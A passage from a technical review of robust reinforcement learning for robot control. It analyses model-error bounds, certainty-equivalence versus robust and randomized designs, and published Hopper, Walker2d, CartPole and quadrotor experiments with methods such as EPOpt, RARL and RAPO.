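Let D be the largest difference between V and V̂ at any state. The first term is then at most γD. In the second term, the model has shifted at most ε/2 of the probability from some next states to others, and no two states differ in value by more than 1/(1 − γ). The term is therefore at most γε/(2(1 − γ)). So D ≤ γD + γε/(2(1 − γ)), which rearranges to

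D ≤ γε/(2(1 − γ)²).

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 49.5, and the largest possible return is 100. A model that misplaces half a percent of the probability at each step could therefore be wrong about a policy's return by about half the maximum. At ε = 0.05 the bound is 247.5, which is more than the largest possible return, so it is uninformative.

Lobel and Parr traced the excess to the recursion, which allows the model to misplace a fresh ε/2 of probability at every step until it has misplaced more than all of it. They instead tracked how much of the two state distributions still overlaps after t steps, which is at least (1 − ε/2)ᵗ. With equal rewards, this gives

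D ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2)),

or 33.1 instead of 49.5 in the first example and 71.2 instead of 247.5 in the second.

No better bound is possible from ε and γ alone, because Lobel and Parr constructed two systems that reach it. In one, a state with reward 1 lasts forever, so the return is 100. In the other, each step has a probability of ε/2 of leading to a state with reward 0 and no exit, which lowers the return to 66.9 for ε = 0.01. In robotics, the state with no exit could be a fall from which the robot can't get up. If a simulator leaves out a 0.5% chance of such a fall at each step, its error per step is small, but the real return is a third lower than the simulated one.

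*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites Lobel and Parr as showing that the lemma's dependence on the horizon and the error is tight, and concludes that progress must come from how people train simulators rather than from sharper analysis. The dependence is tight in the limit of small errors, where the old and new bounds agree, but Lobel and Parr's main point is that the old bound is loose for larger errors.

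The lemma also limits regret. Let π\* be the best policy for the real system θ, and π₀ the best for the nominal model θ₀. Then

regret = [J(π\*, θ) − J(π\*, θ₀)] + [J(π\*, θ₀) − J(π₀, θ₀)] + [J(π₀, θ₀) − J(π₀, θ)].

The middle bracket is zero or negative, because no policy does better than π₀ on the nominal model. Each of the other two brackets compares one policy on two systems, so regret is at most twice the bound, or 66 out of 100 in the first example.

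The lemma has a more basic problem when the dynamics are deterministic, as they are in many robot simulators. A pole of mass 0.1 and one of mass 0.11 generally move to slightly different next states. Each state has probability 1 under one model and 0 under the other, so ε takes its largest possible value, 2, however close the two states are. Even the improved bound is then 99 out of 100. Lobel and Parr mention related work on smoothly varying dynamics, where the distance between the next states can be used to measure the difference between models instead.

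### Why the nominal design does well near the truth

In the scalar system, the extra cost for small errors grew with the square of the error. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, prove that this holds for linear systems of any size. The true system is x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t) + noise, where A and B are now matrices. The engineer has estimates of both, each off by at most ε, and designs the optimal controller for the estimates. If ε is small enough, then

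cost of the nominal design − lowest possible cost ≤ C·ε²,

where C depends on the system and the cost weights. The left-hand side is regret, expressed in costs.

The proof has three steps. First, the solution of the optimality equation, a matrix called P, changes in proportion to ε. Second, the controller's gains depend smoothly on P and on the model, so they also change in proportion to ε. Third, the optimal gains minimize the cost, so the slope of the cost is zero there, and a small error in the gains raises the cost only in proportion to the square of that error, and therefore to ε².

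No single threshold for ε is small enough for every system. Mania and colleagues give the example x(t+1) = x(t) + b·u(t) with a tiny b. An error of just b can make the estimate of b zero, and no controller can stabilise the resulting model. The constant C is larger for systems whose best possible controller takes longer to bring the state back to zero.

A robust design by Dean and co-authors accounts for possible model error when choosing the controller, and its guarantee holds for larger errors than the nominal design's. But the bound on its excess cost is proportional to the model error ε, while the nominal design's is proportional to ε². Since the error of an estimate from N samples usually shrinks like 1/√N, the excess cost shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N for the robust design and 1/N for the nominal one. Dean and co-authors had already seen both differences between the designs in their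 experiments. They also tried a second robust method that only required stability, and it did better than their first when errors were small. Mania and colleagues explain that with small errors the stability requirement does not restrict the choice of controller, so the method in effect returns the nominal design.

Their theorem also covers LQG control. This is consistent with Doyle's result that no single margin holds for all problems, because the error the theorem permits depends on the problem. In Doyle's example with q and σ² at 10,000, the error must be less than a hundredth of a percent when the motor is stronger than modeled.

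### How much data each design needs

Fujinami and colleagues compared nominal, robust and randomized designs on the same data. An engineer runs N experiments on an unknown linear system, each with random commands, and estimates A and B by least squares. The engineer also calculates a confidence ellipsoid, a region around the estimate that contains the true parameters with high probability. Certainty equivalence uses only the estimate. Domain randomization minimises the average cost over the ellipsoid, with every model in it equally likely. Robust control treats the ellipsoid as an uncertainty set, the collection of models it guards against, and minimises the largest regret over it. (Robust control more often minimises the largest cost, but Fujinami and colleagues found regret easier to analyse.)

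The results assume that the whole state is measurable, the noise is Gaussian, the cost weights are known, and some controller can stabilise the true system. They also assume that the true system is linear, so the ellipsoid can contain it. They therefore cover wrong parameter values but not structural mismatch, which is left to future work.

| Design | Main term of the bound on excess cost | Burn-in depends on |
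|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | tr(H·F⁻¹)/N | ‖P‖¹⁰ |
| Domain randomization | tr(H·F⁻¹)/N | ‖P‖¹¹ · max(‖B‖, 1)¹⁶ |
| Robust control | p·‖H·F⁻¹‖/N | the larger of ‖P‖⁴ and 1/r² |

The table leaves out constant factors and terms common to all three. H describes how fast the cost rises as the design parameters move away from the true ones, F describes how much information one experiment gives about each parameter, and p is the number of unknown parameters. tr(H·F⁻¹) is the sum of the diagonal entries of H·F⁻¹, in effect the sum of the contributions of the individual parameter errors. Earlier work showed that no method can beat the first rate. The term for robust control is at least as large, because that design is chosen for the worst direction of error.

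The burn-in is the amount of data needed before the guarantee applies. It depends on the size of P, which is large when even the best controller incurs a high cost. For robust control it also depends on r, defined so that for any set of models within distance r of the true parameters, the optimal controller for one member stabilises all the others. (The exponent 16 for domain randomization is given as 12 in one passage of the text.) These amounts are sufficient, not necessary, so comparing them can mislead. By the formulas, domain randomization needs more data than certainty equivalence, but in the experiments it needed less. Fujinami and colleagues conjecture that its true burn-in lies between those of certainty equivalence and robust control.

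Their scalar example shows how loose such conditions can be. The true system is x(t+1) = 1.05·x(t) + u(t) + noise, the cost is x² + 1000·u², and only the growth factor 1.05 is unknown. A general theorem gives r = 2 × 10⁻¹³, while a direct calculation gives r = 0.75. The optimal controller for the largest growth factor in any set between 0.3 and 1.8 stabilises the system for every factor in that set.

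The direction of the error matters a great deal here. With an estimate of 1.01, certainty equivalence gives the policy u = −0.0424·x, which multiplies the state by 1.0076 at each step, so the state doubles about every 90 steps. Repeating the calculation for other nominal values, with noise of variance 1, gives:

| Nominal growth factor | Multiplier on the true system | Long-run average cost |
|---|---|---|
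| 1.01 | 1.008 | no limit (unstable) |
| 1.02 | 0.994 | 329 |
| 1.05 (true value) | 0.944 | 112 |
| 1.10 | 0.855 | 145 |
| 1.20 | 0.681 | 255 |

An estimate 0.03 too low almost triples the cost, and a controller designed on any estimate below about 1.016 fails to stabilize the system. An estimate 0.15 too high raises the cost less than one 0.03 too low. As in the earlier scalar system with heavily penalized actions, a controller designed for a system that is easier to control than the real one acts too weakly. The robust guarantee in this example comes from designing for the most unstable model in the set, which amounts to nominal design with a deliberately pessimistic nominal value.

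Fujinami and colleagues also ran simulations on a linear system with three state variables, each growing by about 1% per step without control. Over 500 repetitions, domain randomization and robust control stabilised it with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence. With more data, domain randomization improved faster than robust control and caught up with certainty equivalence. They also simulated a pendulum, which is nonlinear and so not covered by the theorems, and compared only domain randomization and certainty equivalence over 100 repetitions. Domain randomization again did better with little data, and the two improved at the same rate with more. At least in these problems, an engineer with plenty of data and a model of the right form has little to gain from using anything other than certainty equivalence.

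### Why training scores are too optimistic

The results so far compare a policy's cost with the best possible cost, while others concern the score a policy reaches in training. *Domain Randomization for Simulation-Based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment* (Muratore, Treede and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term "simulation optimization bias" to robot learning, but the idea is older. Hobbs and Hepenstal had proved for linear programs that optimising with estimated coefficients gives optimistic results, and optimisation researchers had studied a related "optimality gap" since the 1990s.

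Suppose the simulator draws n models at random from a family, and training finds the policy πₙ with the highest average return on those n models. Write Ĵₙ(π) for a policy's average return on the sample and J(π) for its average return on the whole family. Averaged over all the samples the simulator might have drawn,

E[Ĵₙ(πₙ)] ≥ max J(π) ≥ E[J(πₙ)].

Training picks the policy that scores highest on the sample, so πₙ scores at least as well there as the policy that is best for the whole family. The family-best policy's sample score averages to max J(π), which gives the first inequality. The second inequality holds because no policy can beat the best one on the family.

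In a made-up example, a floor is equally likely to be dry or slippery. A fast gait scores 100 on the dry floor and 0 on the slippery one, while a careful gait scores 60 on both. The careful gait has the higher average across the two floors, 60 against 50. If training uses one randomly drawn floor, half the time that floor is dry and training picks the fast gait, which scores 100 on it. The other half of the time the floor is slippery and training picks the careful gait, which scores 60.

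| Floors drawn for training | Average training score | Best possible family average | Average actually earned on the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 60 | 55 |
| 2 | 70 | 60 | 57.5 |

The training score overstates what the policy earns by 25 points with one floor and by 12.5 with two. The 2018 paper defines simulation optimization bias as the gap between the last two columns, which is the loss from choosing the wrong policy. In their later review, Muratore and colleagues describe the bias as always optimistic, which fits the gap between the first two columns better. They also report that the bias shrinks on average as the number of models grows. The 2018 method relies on this, adding models to the training sample until an upper estimate of the bias falls below a chosen threshold.

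Training on one nominal model corresponds to n = 1, where the bias is largest, but the inequality applies only if the nominal model is drawn at random from the same family as the test systems. That condition would roughly hold if a manufacturer took one robot off the production line, measured it exactly, trained a policy on that model and installed that policy on all the other robots. The training score would be too high on average over the choice of robot, though it could be too low for any particular one.

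Most nominal values are not drawn at random. If an engineer instead picks the midpoint of a range, a simulator default or a deliberately difficult setting, the inequality guarantees nothing about the training score. Suppose the careful gait scored 70 on the dry floor and still 60 on the slippery one. An engineer who chose the slippery floor as the nominal model would train the careful gait and see a score of 60, which is below its average of 65 on the family. The inequality also does not cover a real machine outside the family, such as one with friction that every simulated model lacks. A policy can exploit such an omission no matter how many models the simulator draws.

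## A simulated hopping robot trained at different body masses

Most results so far concern linear systems, where a short calculation gives the range of models a policy can tolerate. A hopping robot alternates between flight and contact with the ground, and its policy is usually a neural network. No such calculation exists for this system, so researchers have to find the range with a parameter sweep.

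The Hopper, a standard simulated robot, is a single leg that moves in a vertical plane. Three motorised joints connect its torso, upper leg, lower leg and foot. Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, trained policies for it at different torso masses. Each policy observes 12 numbers, the positions and velocities of the robot's parts, and outputs three torques. The torso's mass is not among the observations. The reward at each step is

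r = v − 0.001·|u|² + 1,

where v is the forward speed and u the list of torques. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps and ends early if the torso drops too low or tilts too far. Because of the constant 1, a robot that simply stood still for the whole episode would score about 1,000. Rajeswaran and colleagues take a return above roughly 2,500 to mean that the robot moved forward for the whole episode without falling.

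### Three nominal masses

The researchers trained three policies, each with the torso mass fixed at a different value: 3, 6 or 9. They used TRPO, a learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. Each policy received 150 updates, with 240 episodes per update. They then froze the policies and tested each one across a range of torso masses.

Each of the three policies became unstable at masses only slightly different from the one it was trained on, and the hopper fell over when it tried to move forward. Rajeswaran and colleagues plotted the returns as curves and did not list the masses at which each policy begins to fail.

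They trained a fourth policy with their own method, EPOpt, on torso masses drawn from a bell curve with mean 6 and standard deviation 1.5. It hopped at almost all the tested masses with almost no loss of return. Since one policy can hop across almost the whole range, the heavier and lighter robots are not too difficult to control, and most of what the three single-mass policies lost there was regret. The EPOpt policy had the same kind of network and no information about the mass, so a missing sensor or a lack of network capacity does not explain why the single-mass policies failed.

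In the scalar system, training at one well-chosen motor strength gave the same policy as training on the whole range, but training the hopper only at mass 6, the centre of the bell curve, did not. Only three nominal masses were tried, so another might do somewhat better, but no single mass is likely to give a policy that covers the range, because these policies work only when the mass changes slightly.

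### Training on the worst episodes

EPOpt repeats four steps:

1. Draw 240 models from the chosen distribution.
2. Run the current policy for one episode on each model.
3. Rank the episodes by return and keep the worst fraction, ε. For ε = 0.1, that leaves 24 episodes.
4. Update the policy with TRPO on those episodes alone.

The method aims to maximise the average return on the worst fraction ε of the models, a quantity called the conditional value at risk. With ε = 1, it is ordinary domain randomization. As ε shrinks, it approaches the worst-case objective of robust Markov decision processes. Small values of ε made early learning unstable, because a policy that learns only from its worst episodes has little chance to discover good ones. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore used ε = 1 for the early updates.

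The method ranks episodes, although its objective is about models. Because each model gets only one episode, a bad start can put an easy robot among the 24 selected, or a lucky episode can keep a difficult one out.

The mass sweep cannot show why EPOpt did better, because its policy differed from the other three both in training on many masses and in learning mostly from its failures. A second experiment partly separates the effects of these differences. Rajeswaran and colleagues varied torso mass from 3 to 9, ground friction from 1.5 to 2.5, joint damping from 1 to 4 and joint inertia from 0.5 to 1.5. They trained policies on this distribution with several values of ε and another policy on the mean model alone, then tested all of them on a grid of parameter values.

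| Training | Mean return | 10th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean model only | 1,710 | 414 | 1,323 | 3,088 |
| Varied models, all episodes (ε = 1) | 3,224 | 1,354 | 3,461 | 3,557 |
| Varied models, worst half (ε = 0.5) | 3,122 | 1,196 | 3,430 | 3,481 |
| Varied models, worst tenth (ε = 0.1) | 3,063 | 2,848 | 3,286 | 3,336 |
| Varied models, worst twentieth (ε = 0.05) | 2,889 | 2,633 | 2,939 | 2,966 |

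Training on varied models (ε = 1) nearly doubled the mean return compared with training on the nominal model. Training on only the worst tenth (ε = 0.1) then lowered the mean by 5% but more than doubled the 10th percentile. If a return below 2,500 counts as a fall, the nominal-trained policy fell in between half and three quarters of the tests. The policy trained with ε = 1 fell in between a quarter and a half, and the one trained with ε = 0.1 fell in between 5% and 10%.

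Training on the worst half brought no benefit at the 10th percentile, so the gain did not grow steadily as ε fell. This result is hard to interpret. The percentiles Rajeswaran and colleagues report for a given model reflect different starting conditions, not repeated training runs, so a second run at each ε might give a different pattern. The policies with small ε also learned from fewer episodes per update, so the amount of data changed along with the focus on failures.

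### Pushing the robot instead of changing its mass

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) widened the range of masses a policy could tolerate without varying the mass in training. Its method, RARL, trains a second policy, the adversary, to make the robot fail. On the Hopper, the adversary applies a horizontal and vertical force to the foot at every step, and its reward is the negative of the hopper's. The two policies train in turn, each held fixed while the other learns. Torso mass and friction stay at their default values, which for the mass is 3.53.

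A force can stand in for a change of mass because of Newton's second law. Suppose the leg pushes a torso of mass m upwards with force F, and the torso accelerates upwards at a. Then m·a = F − m·g. If the torso is heavier by Δm, the equation becomes (m + Δm)·a = F − (m + Δm)·g, which rearranges to

m·a = F − m·g − Δm·(a + g).

The heavier torso therefore moves exactly as the nominal one would under an extra downward force of Δm·(a + g). On landing, a is positive, so the extra force exceeds the added weight. In free fall, a = −g, so the extra force is zero. A policy that could withstand every push of this size on the torso would also withstand the added mass.

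However, the adversary pushes the foot, so it cannot reproduce this force exactly. It learned to push horizontally against the hopper's motion while the hopper was in the air, and to counteract gravity and reduce friction while it was on the ground, an effect more like a slippery floor than a heavy torso.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with RARL and 50 with plain TRPO, each from a different random seed. When they changed the torso mass or the friction, the RARL policies kept higher returns than the TRPO policies. They published these results as graphs and gave numbers only for the best policies on the nominal model. On the nominal Hopper, the best TRPO policy scored 3,614 and the best RARL policy scored 3,590.

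Across all 50 seeds, however, RARL had a higher mean on the nominal Hopper and a much smaller spread. TRPO's training runs evidently varied a lot in quality. If the mass sweep averages over all 50 policies, some of RARL's advantage may come from fewer poor training runs rather than greater tolerance of changes in mass.

*Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (2022) reports a replication on the two-legged HalfCheetah, where agents trained with RARL again coped better with shifts than agents trained without an adversary. The method can be difficult to train. Pinto and colleagues warn that a very strong adversary makes learning unstable, and *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) cites work by Zhang and co-authors that found instability even in simple linear systems with quadratic costs. But where RARL works, its results show that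 two policies trained at the same nominal mass of 3.53 can tolerate quite different ranges of mass.

### Later sweeps with other learning algorithms

Both studies used TRPO, but later sweeps make it unlikely that their results reflected a weakness of that one algorithm. In *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019) tested TRPO, PPO and DDPG on five simulated robots, with 12 training seeds for each combination. At the start of each test episode, they drew new physical parameters from a bell curve around the defaults. For the Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d, these parameters were body mass, wind, friction and gravity.

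The decline was more gradual than in the EPOpt sweep. On Walker2d, PPO policies trained at the defaults scored 3,725 without a shift, 3,229 with a curve width of 0.2, and 2,462 with a width of 0.4. The average score can decline gradually even if a policy works well up to some mass and fails suddenly beyond it, because widening the curve raises the share of episodes in which the robot falls.

Domain randomization did not always help. Walker2d policies trained with a randomization width of 0.2 scored 2,985 at that width, less than policies trained on the nominal model, and the two did about equally well at 0.4. On the Hopper, a score combining the returns at all widths was 1,640 with nominal training and 1,940 with randomization, but both figures varied by more than 400 between seeds.

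Zhao and colleagues also found that the versions of PPO with the highest training returns tended to do worse under shifts. For the Hopper, the correlation was −0.42, but with only seven versions, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance. For a double pendulum, the correlation was positive.

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Shifting Dynamics During Deployment*, Stanton, Fakoor and colleagues ran the sweep with SAC, an algorithm that rewards some randomness in the policy's actions. They used 10 seeds and multiplied the masses of all the robot's parts by the same factor, which has nearly the same effect as weakening all its motors. High return on the nominal Hopper again did not guarantee high return after a shift. Training with an adversary that slightly altered the robot's next state widened the range of masses the policy tolerated on the Hopper, the Walker2d and a four-legged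 robot, but helped little on the HalfCheetah or a humanoid.

In *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026) varied torso mass and friction, as Pinto and colleagues had, but with a model-based learner called MBPO. MBPO uses 125,000 steps in the nominal simulator to train several neural networks to predict the robot's next state, and it trains the policy on their predictions. Across five seeds, with 20 test episodes per policy, the returns of the plain MBPO policies still fell as the Hopper's mass or friction moved away from nominal.

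Herremans and colleagues then improved these policies without retraining any network. At each step of the test, their method

1. predicts up to 40 steps ahead with the learned networks,
2. shifts each predicted state slightly in the direction that most lowers the expected return,
3. cuts the prediction short if the networks disagree too much, and
4. chooses the action that does best under these pessimistic predictions.

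This reduced the loss of return in every sweep. On the Hopper, planning ahead without the pessimistic shifts in step 2 brought little of the benefit. This makes sense because the learned networks describe a robot of nominal mass, so a plan that relies on their exact predictions is based on the wrong mass. The pessimistic shifts leave room for error, as a deliberately difficult nominal model does, but they can be added after training.

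Results were stable for shift sizes between 0.045 and 0.075 and deteriorated at 0.12. Herremans and colleagues set such values by hand, adjusting them until robustness stopped improving. If they judged robustness on the same shifted robots that appear in the results, the reported gains are probably somewhat too high. The method is also slow, taking 0.09 seconds per step on a fast graphics card, while the Hopper's control step lasts 0.008 seconds of simulated time.

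*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 robust algorithms, including RARL and domain randomization, with six standard ones under 220 kinds of shift. The robust group scored 10.3 points higher under the mildest shifts and 5.1 points higher under the strongest, on a scale where 0 and 100 are fixed reference returns for each task. Domain randomization with SAC did best under changed dynamics.

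They also tested the two strongest algorithms overall on the Hopper under several disturbances. Delaying actions reduced the score by about two thirds, and changing the dynamics reduced it even more. These tests combine mass with other parameters, so they don't isolate the effect of mass, but they show that newer training methods have not removed the problem.

### States the policy never met in training

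The scalar policy u = −k·x responds to every tilt in the same proportion, whether or not that tilt occurred in training. It failed on some motors only because k was wrong for them. A neural network can also fail because the robot reaches states that did not occur in training. Training adjusts the network's weights to improve the torques in states the robot visits, but does not constrain the output in other states. With a heavier torso, the hopper's knee may bend further on landing, and the robot may take off with a combination of posture and speed that never occurred in training. A poor torque there takes it to a state even further from those in training, and after a few such steps it falls.

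There is evidence for parts of this explanation. *Policy Regularization on Globally Accessible States in Cross-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a grid-world example in which moving the lava changes which squares the best policy can reach, so a shift in dynamics can change which states occur. For policies that copy an expert's demonstrations, *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (2023) describes how small errors can accumulate until the policy reaches states outside its training data, where it often fails. A hopper that learns by trial and error is better prepared because its early mistakes put it in many awkward states during training.

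The Hopper's torso mass affects nearly every step, including those that start from familiar states. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022) argues that a shift confined to a few states matters only because it leads the agent to unfamiliar ones, but that argument doesn't apply to a change in torso mass.

The closest evidence from the Hopper is another EPOpt experiment, in which Rajeswaran and colleagues kept the torso mass at 6 throughout training and varied only friction, damping and inertia. The resulting policy tolerated a broad range of masses, though not as broad as when the mass varied too. Varying friction and damping presumably took the robot through more postures and speeds, some of which also occur with a heavier torso. RARL's pushes may help in the same way. But both kinds of training could also have produced a gait with more room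 for error, which would tolerate extra mass even if the heavier robot met no new states.

Results on network size give only weak support. A smaller network has less freedom to produce odd outputs away from its training data, and Zhao and colleagues found that reducing PPO's hidden layers from 64 units to 16 raised the Hopper's combined score from 1,640 to 1,970. But scores varied by more than 500 between seeds at both sizes, so 12 seeds are too few to establish the difference. Herremans and colleagues saw a clearer failure outside the training data on a simulated arm. When they removed the check for disagreement between networks, their method did worse than the unmodified policy. However, the networks that failed were the ones that predict the next state, and the policy network may behave differently.

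One could test this directly by recording the states in which the heavier hopper begins to fail, then starting a hopper of nominal mass from those states with the same policy. If the nominal hopper also falls where another policy could have saved it, the policy's outputs in those states are bad even for the body it trained on. If it recovers, the policy can handle those states, and the heavier hopper failed because the torques did not suit its body. None of these Hopper studies reports such a test, so the share of failures due to unvisited states is unknown.

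## Training against a set of models centred on the nominal one

The hopper experiments showed which masses a policy tolerated, but only after training had finished. In a robust Markov decision process, the engineer instead chooses a set of models first, then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case return over that set.

Let P₀(s′|s, a) be the nominal probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The uncertainty set U(s, a) contains every distribution P over next states that satisfies

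D(P, P₀(·|s, a)) ≤ σ,

where D measures how far apart two distributions are and σ is the radius of the set. With σ = 0, only the nominal model is left. One common choice for D is total variation, the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. It is infinite if P allows an outcome that P₀ rules out.

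Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, give the equation that the best worst-case values satisfy, the robust Bellman equation. With a discount factor γ it reads

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · min over P in U(s, a) of Σ P(s′)·V(s′),

V(s) = max over a of Q(s, a).

Here Q(s, a) is the worst-case return after taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the worst-case return from s under the best policy. The only change from the ordinary equation is the minimum, which replaces the nominal model's average over next states with the lowest average under any model in the set.

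The equation assumes rectangularity, which means that the worst distribution for one state and action doesn't restrict the worst distribution for any other. This makes the problem solvable one state at a time, but physical parameters don't vary independently from state to state. Suppose a hopper loses 10 points at take-off if it is too heavy and 10 points on landing if it is too light. With a fixed mass, it loses at most 10. A rectangular set also includes a hopper that is heavy at take-off and light on landing, which loses 20. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, point out that domain randomization, which keeps the parameters fixed for a whole episode, is weaker than this step-by-step worst case.

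### Why the centre still matters

In a made-up example, a robot comes to two ditches. At each one it can jump, which earns 100 if it lands and 0 if it falls in, or take a detour, which earns 70. The models in the uncertainty set differ in the odds that a jump lands, but the detour is safe in all of them.

| | Nominal chance of landing | Real chance | Worst-case value of jumping, σ = 0.10 | Robust choice |
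|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ditch A | 95% | 85% | 85 | jump |
| Ditch B | 75% | 75% | 65 | detour |

The nominal model is wrong only about ditch A. To contain the real system, the set needs a radius σ of at least 0.10, and the standard definition uses the same radius everywhere. The robot therefore takes the detour at ditch B and loses 5 points, although the nominal model was exactly right there. If the engineer corrected the figure for ditch A, σ could be close to zero and the robot would jump both ditches. If the engineer kept the wrong centre and reduced the radius to 0.05, the set would exclude the real system, and the worst-case estimate for the jump at ditch A would be 90, when its real value is 85.

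Kim and Sreenath bound how far the worst-case return can fall below the nominal return. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a KL radius of ε, the difference is at most γ·√(2ε)/(1 − γ)². They describe ε as a way to control the trade-off between robustness and performance. But with γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 1,400, even though no return can exceed 100. At this γ, the bound is informative only for ε below about 0.00005, so like the simulation lemma, it is of little use for long tasks.

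The centre also determines the learner's training data. In the setting that Ghosh and colleagues study, all the data come from the nominal system, and they note that transitions important in the worst case may occur there rarely or never. A larger radius therefore makes the policy more pessimistic about unfamiliar states without adding any data from them.

### CartPole with a robustness radius

Ghosh and colleagues trained policies for 500 episodes on the nominal CartPole, where a perfect episode scores 500. They then tested the frozen policies with some of their chosen pushes replaced by random ones, with a weaker push, and with a shorter or longer pole. They compared their method with three that have no robustness term: DQN (a standard algorithm that learns the return of each action) and two versions of GOLF (another value-learning method). They averaged the results over three training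 seeds and 20 test episodes.

| Change at test time | Robust method | Methods without robustness | Best σ | Best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–50% of pushes random | 15–30% above the best alternative | – | 0.6 | 0 |
| Push weakened by 40–80% | about 150–400 | DQN below 260, GOLF about 60–380 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pole length 25–200% of nominal | near 500 | best about 330–480 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The radius σ sets the level of robustness. A second network learns a correction for the worst case, and the tolerance β determines how far that correction can stray from its constraint before training penalises it. Ghosh and colleagues tried β = 0, 0.5 and 1 and reported the best value for each kind of shift. An engineer who doesn't know whether the real machine will have a weak motor or unreliable commands can't choose β this way, so the reported returns are somewhat optimistic.

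Some of the advantage may also come from better training on the nominal pole. The tested lengths include the nominal one, so the best method without robustness apparently scored no more than about 480 even there. But in experiments by Jayawardana and colleagues, four standard algorithms all reached a perfect score on the default cart-pole.

A more basic difficulty is that the uncertainty set doesn't contain the longer poles. CartPole is deterministic, so each push on the nominal pole leads to one next state with probability 1. On a pole of another length, the same push leads to a slightly different state, also with probability 1. The total variation distance is therefore 1 however small the change in length, and a set with σ = 0.5 excludes the changed pole. It excludes a weaker push for the same reason. The set with σ = 0.6 does contain all the random-action tests. If a random push replaces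 the chosen one with probability ρ, half of the random pushes match the chosen one anyway, so the distance is only ρ/2.

Even so, solving the robust equation exactly wouldn't favour a more robust policy here. If the set allows any next state, the worst case at each step is that the pole falls with probability σ. The equation then becomes

V(s) = 1 + γ·(1 − σ)·V(s′),

which is the ordinary equation with a smaller discount factor, 0.495 instead of 0.99 for σ = 0.5. Any policy that never drops the nominal pole still gets the highest possible value, whether it holds the pole nearly still or lets it swing close to the limit. If the set excludes outcomes that the nominal model rules out, as the theory of Ghosh and colleagues assumes, it contains only the nominal pole.

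The gains must therefore come from how the networks learn, but the printed procedure doesn't make clear why. It adds the learned correction to the ordinary training target and trains the second network to keep the size of the correction at or below β. With β = 0, a fully trained second network would make the correction zero, which leaves ordinary Q-learning. In tests at one chosen shift of each kind, increasing σ from 0.2 to 0.6 raised returns by 30–80% for weaker pushes and by 50–150% for changed pole lengths. Widening the second network from 64 to 256 units per layer raised them by 50–180% and 100–250% respectively, so the size of the network mattered at least as much as the radius.

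### Walker2d with a mixture of models at the centre

Kim and Sreenath's method, RAPO, handles deterministic simulators differently. For a KL set, the worst distribution has a simple form:

P(s′) ∝ P₀(s′)·e^(−η·V(s′)).

It gives more weight to next states with low values, and η, which depends on the radius, sets how much more. But this can only reweight next states that the nominal model already allows, and a deterministic simulator allows just one. RAPO therefore replaces the single nominal model at the centre of the set with a mixture of simulators whose parameters are scaled up or down. Each round of training has four steps:

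1. Run the current policy on the nominal model.
2. For each state and action it visited, compute possible next states with simulators drawn from the mixture, and combine their values into a pessimistic average using the formula above. A small network predicts η.
3. Update the policy with PPO, using these pessimistic values as targets.
4. Give more weight in the mixture to the simulators on which the policy does worst, within a fixed limit.

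The policy acts only on the nominal robot, but it learns from estimates of what its actions would have led to on other robots.

Kim and Sreenath tested RAPO on Walker2d. They varied mass, inertia, friction and motor torque one at a time from 0.5 to 1.5 times nominal, with five seeds per setting. They call 0.8 to 1.2 the range within the training conditions. They also write that policies train under nominal dynamics, which can't be true of every method they compared:

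| Method | Models on which the policy acts in training | Returns outside 0.8–1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | nominal only | collapse |
| PPO with domain randomization | varied | decline more slowly |
| RARL, with a trained adversary | nominal, plus disturbing forces | unstable |
| EPOpt | varied, with emphasis on the worst episodes | conservative |
| RAPO | nominal, with targets from varied models | decline modestly |

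The middle column is inferred from how each method works, because Kim and Sreenath don't list a training range for each one. The range of 0.8 to 1.2 presumably applies to the methods that vary the parameters. For PPO, every value except 1.0 is a shift. PPO's returns were close to RAPO's inside the range and collapsed only beyond it, so this policy, trained only on the nominal model, tolerated changes of about 20% in a single parameter. Kim and Sreenath plotted the returns as curves and gave no numbers for the differences.

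The friction sweep tested fewer distinct conditions than it appears to, because raising the friction coefficient above its nominal value didn't change the frictional force. All the tests from 1.0 to 1.5 were in effect the same test. The methods had equal numbers of training steps, but RAPO used more computation because it also simulated extra next states for every step it recorded.

Removing parts of RAPO helps separate the effect of pessimism from that of training on varied models. Without simulator reweighting or the network that predicts η, training reduces to PPO on an evenly weighted mixture, and returns fell most steeply outside the range. The number of simulators mattered less. With 4, 8, 16 and 32 of them, the normalised return on Walker2d was 0.65, 0.70, 0.73 and 0.75, and the spread between seeds was about 0.05.

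A second task has results for all five methods. In it, a simulated 0.28 kg quadrotor carried a payload on a cable along a set path. Training covered payloads up to 0.25 kg and cables up to 0.5 m. The shifted test used a 0.5 kg payload on a 1 m cable, with random disturbances up to twice as strong as in training.

| Method | Crashes after the shift | Tracking error in training conditions (cm) | Tracking error after the shift (cm) |
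|---|---|---|---|
| RAPO | 0% | 7.6 | 9.4 |
| PPO with domain randomization | 12% | 7.8 | 14.6 |
| EPOpt | 16% | 9.1 | 13.9 |
| RARL | 25% | 8.4 | 15.2 |
| PPO | 40% | 7.5 | 18.2 |

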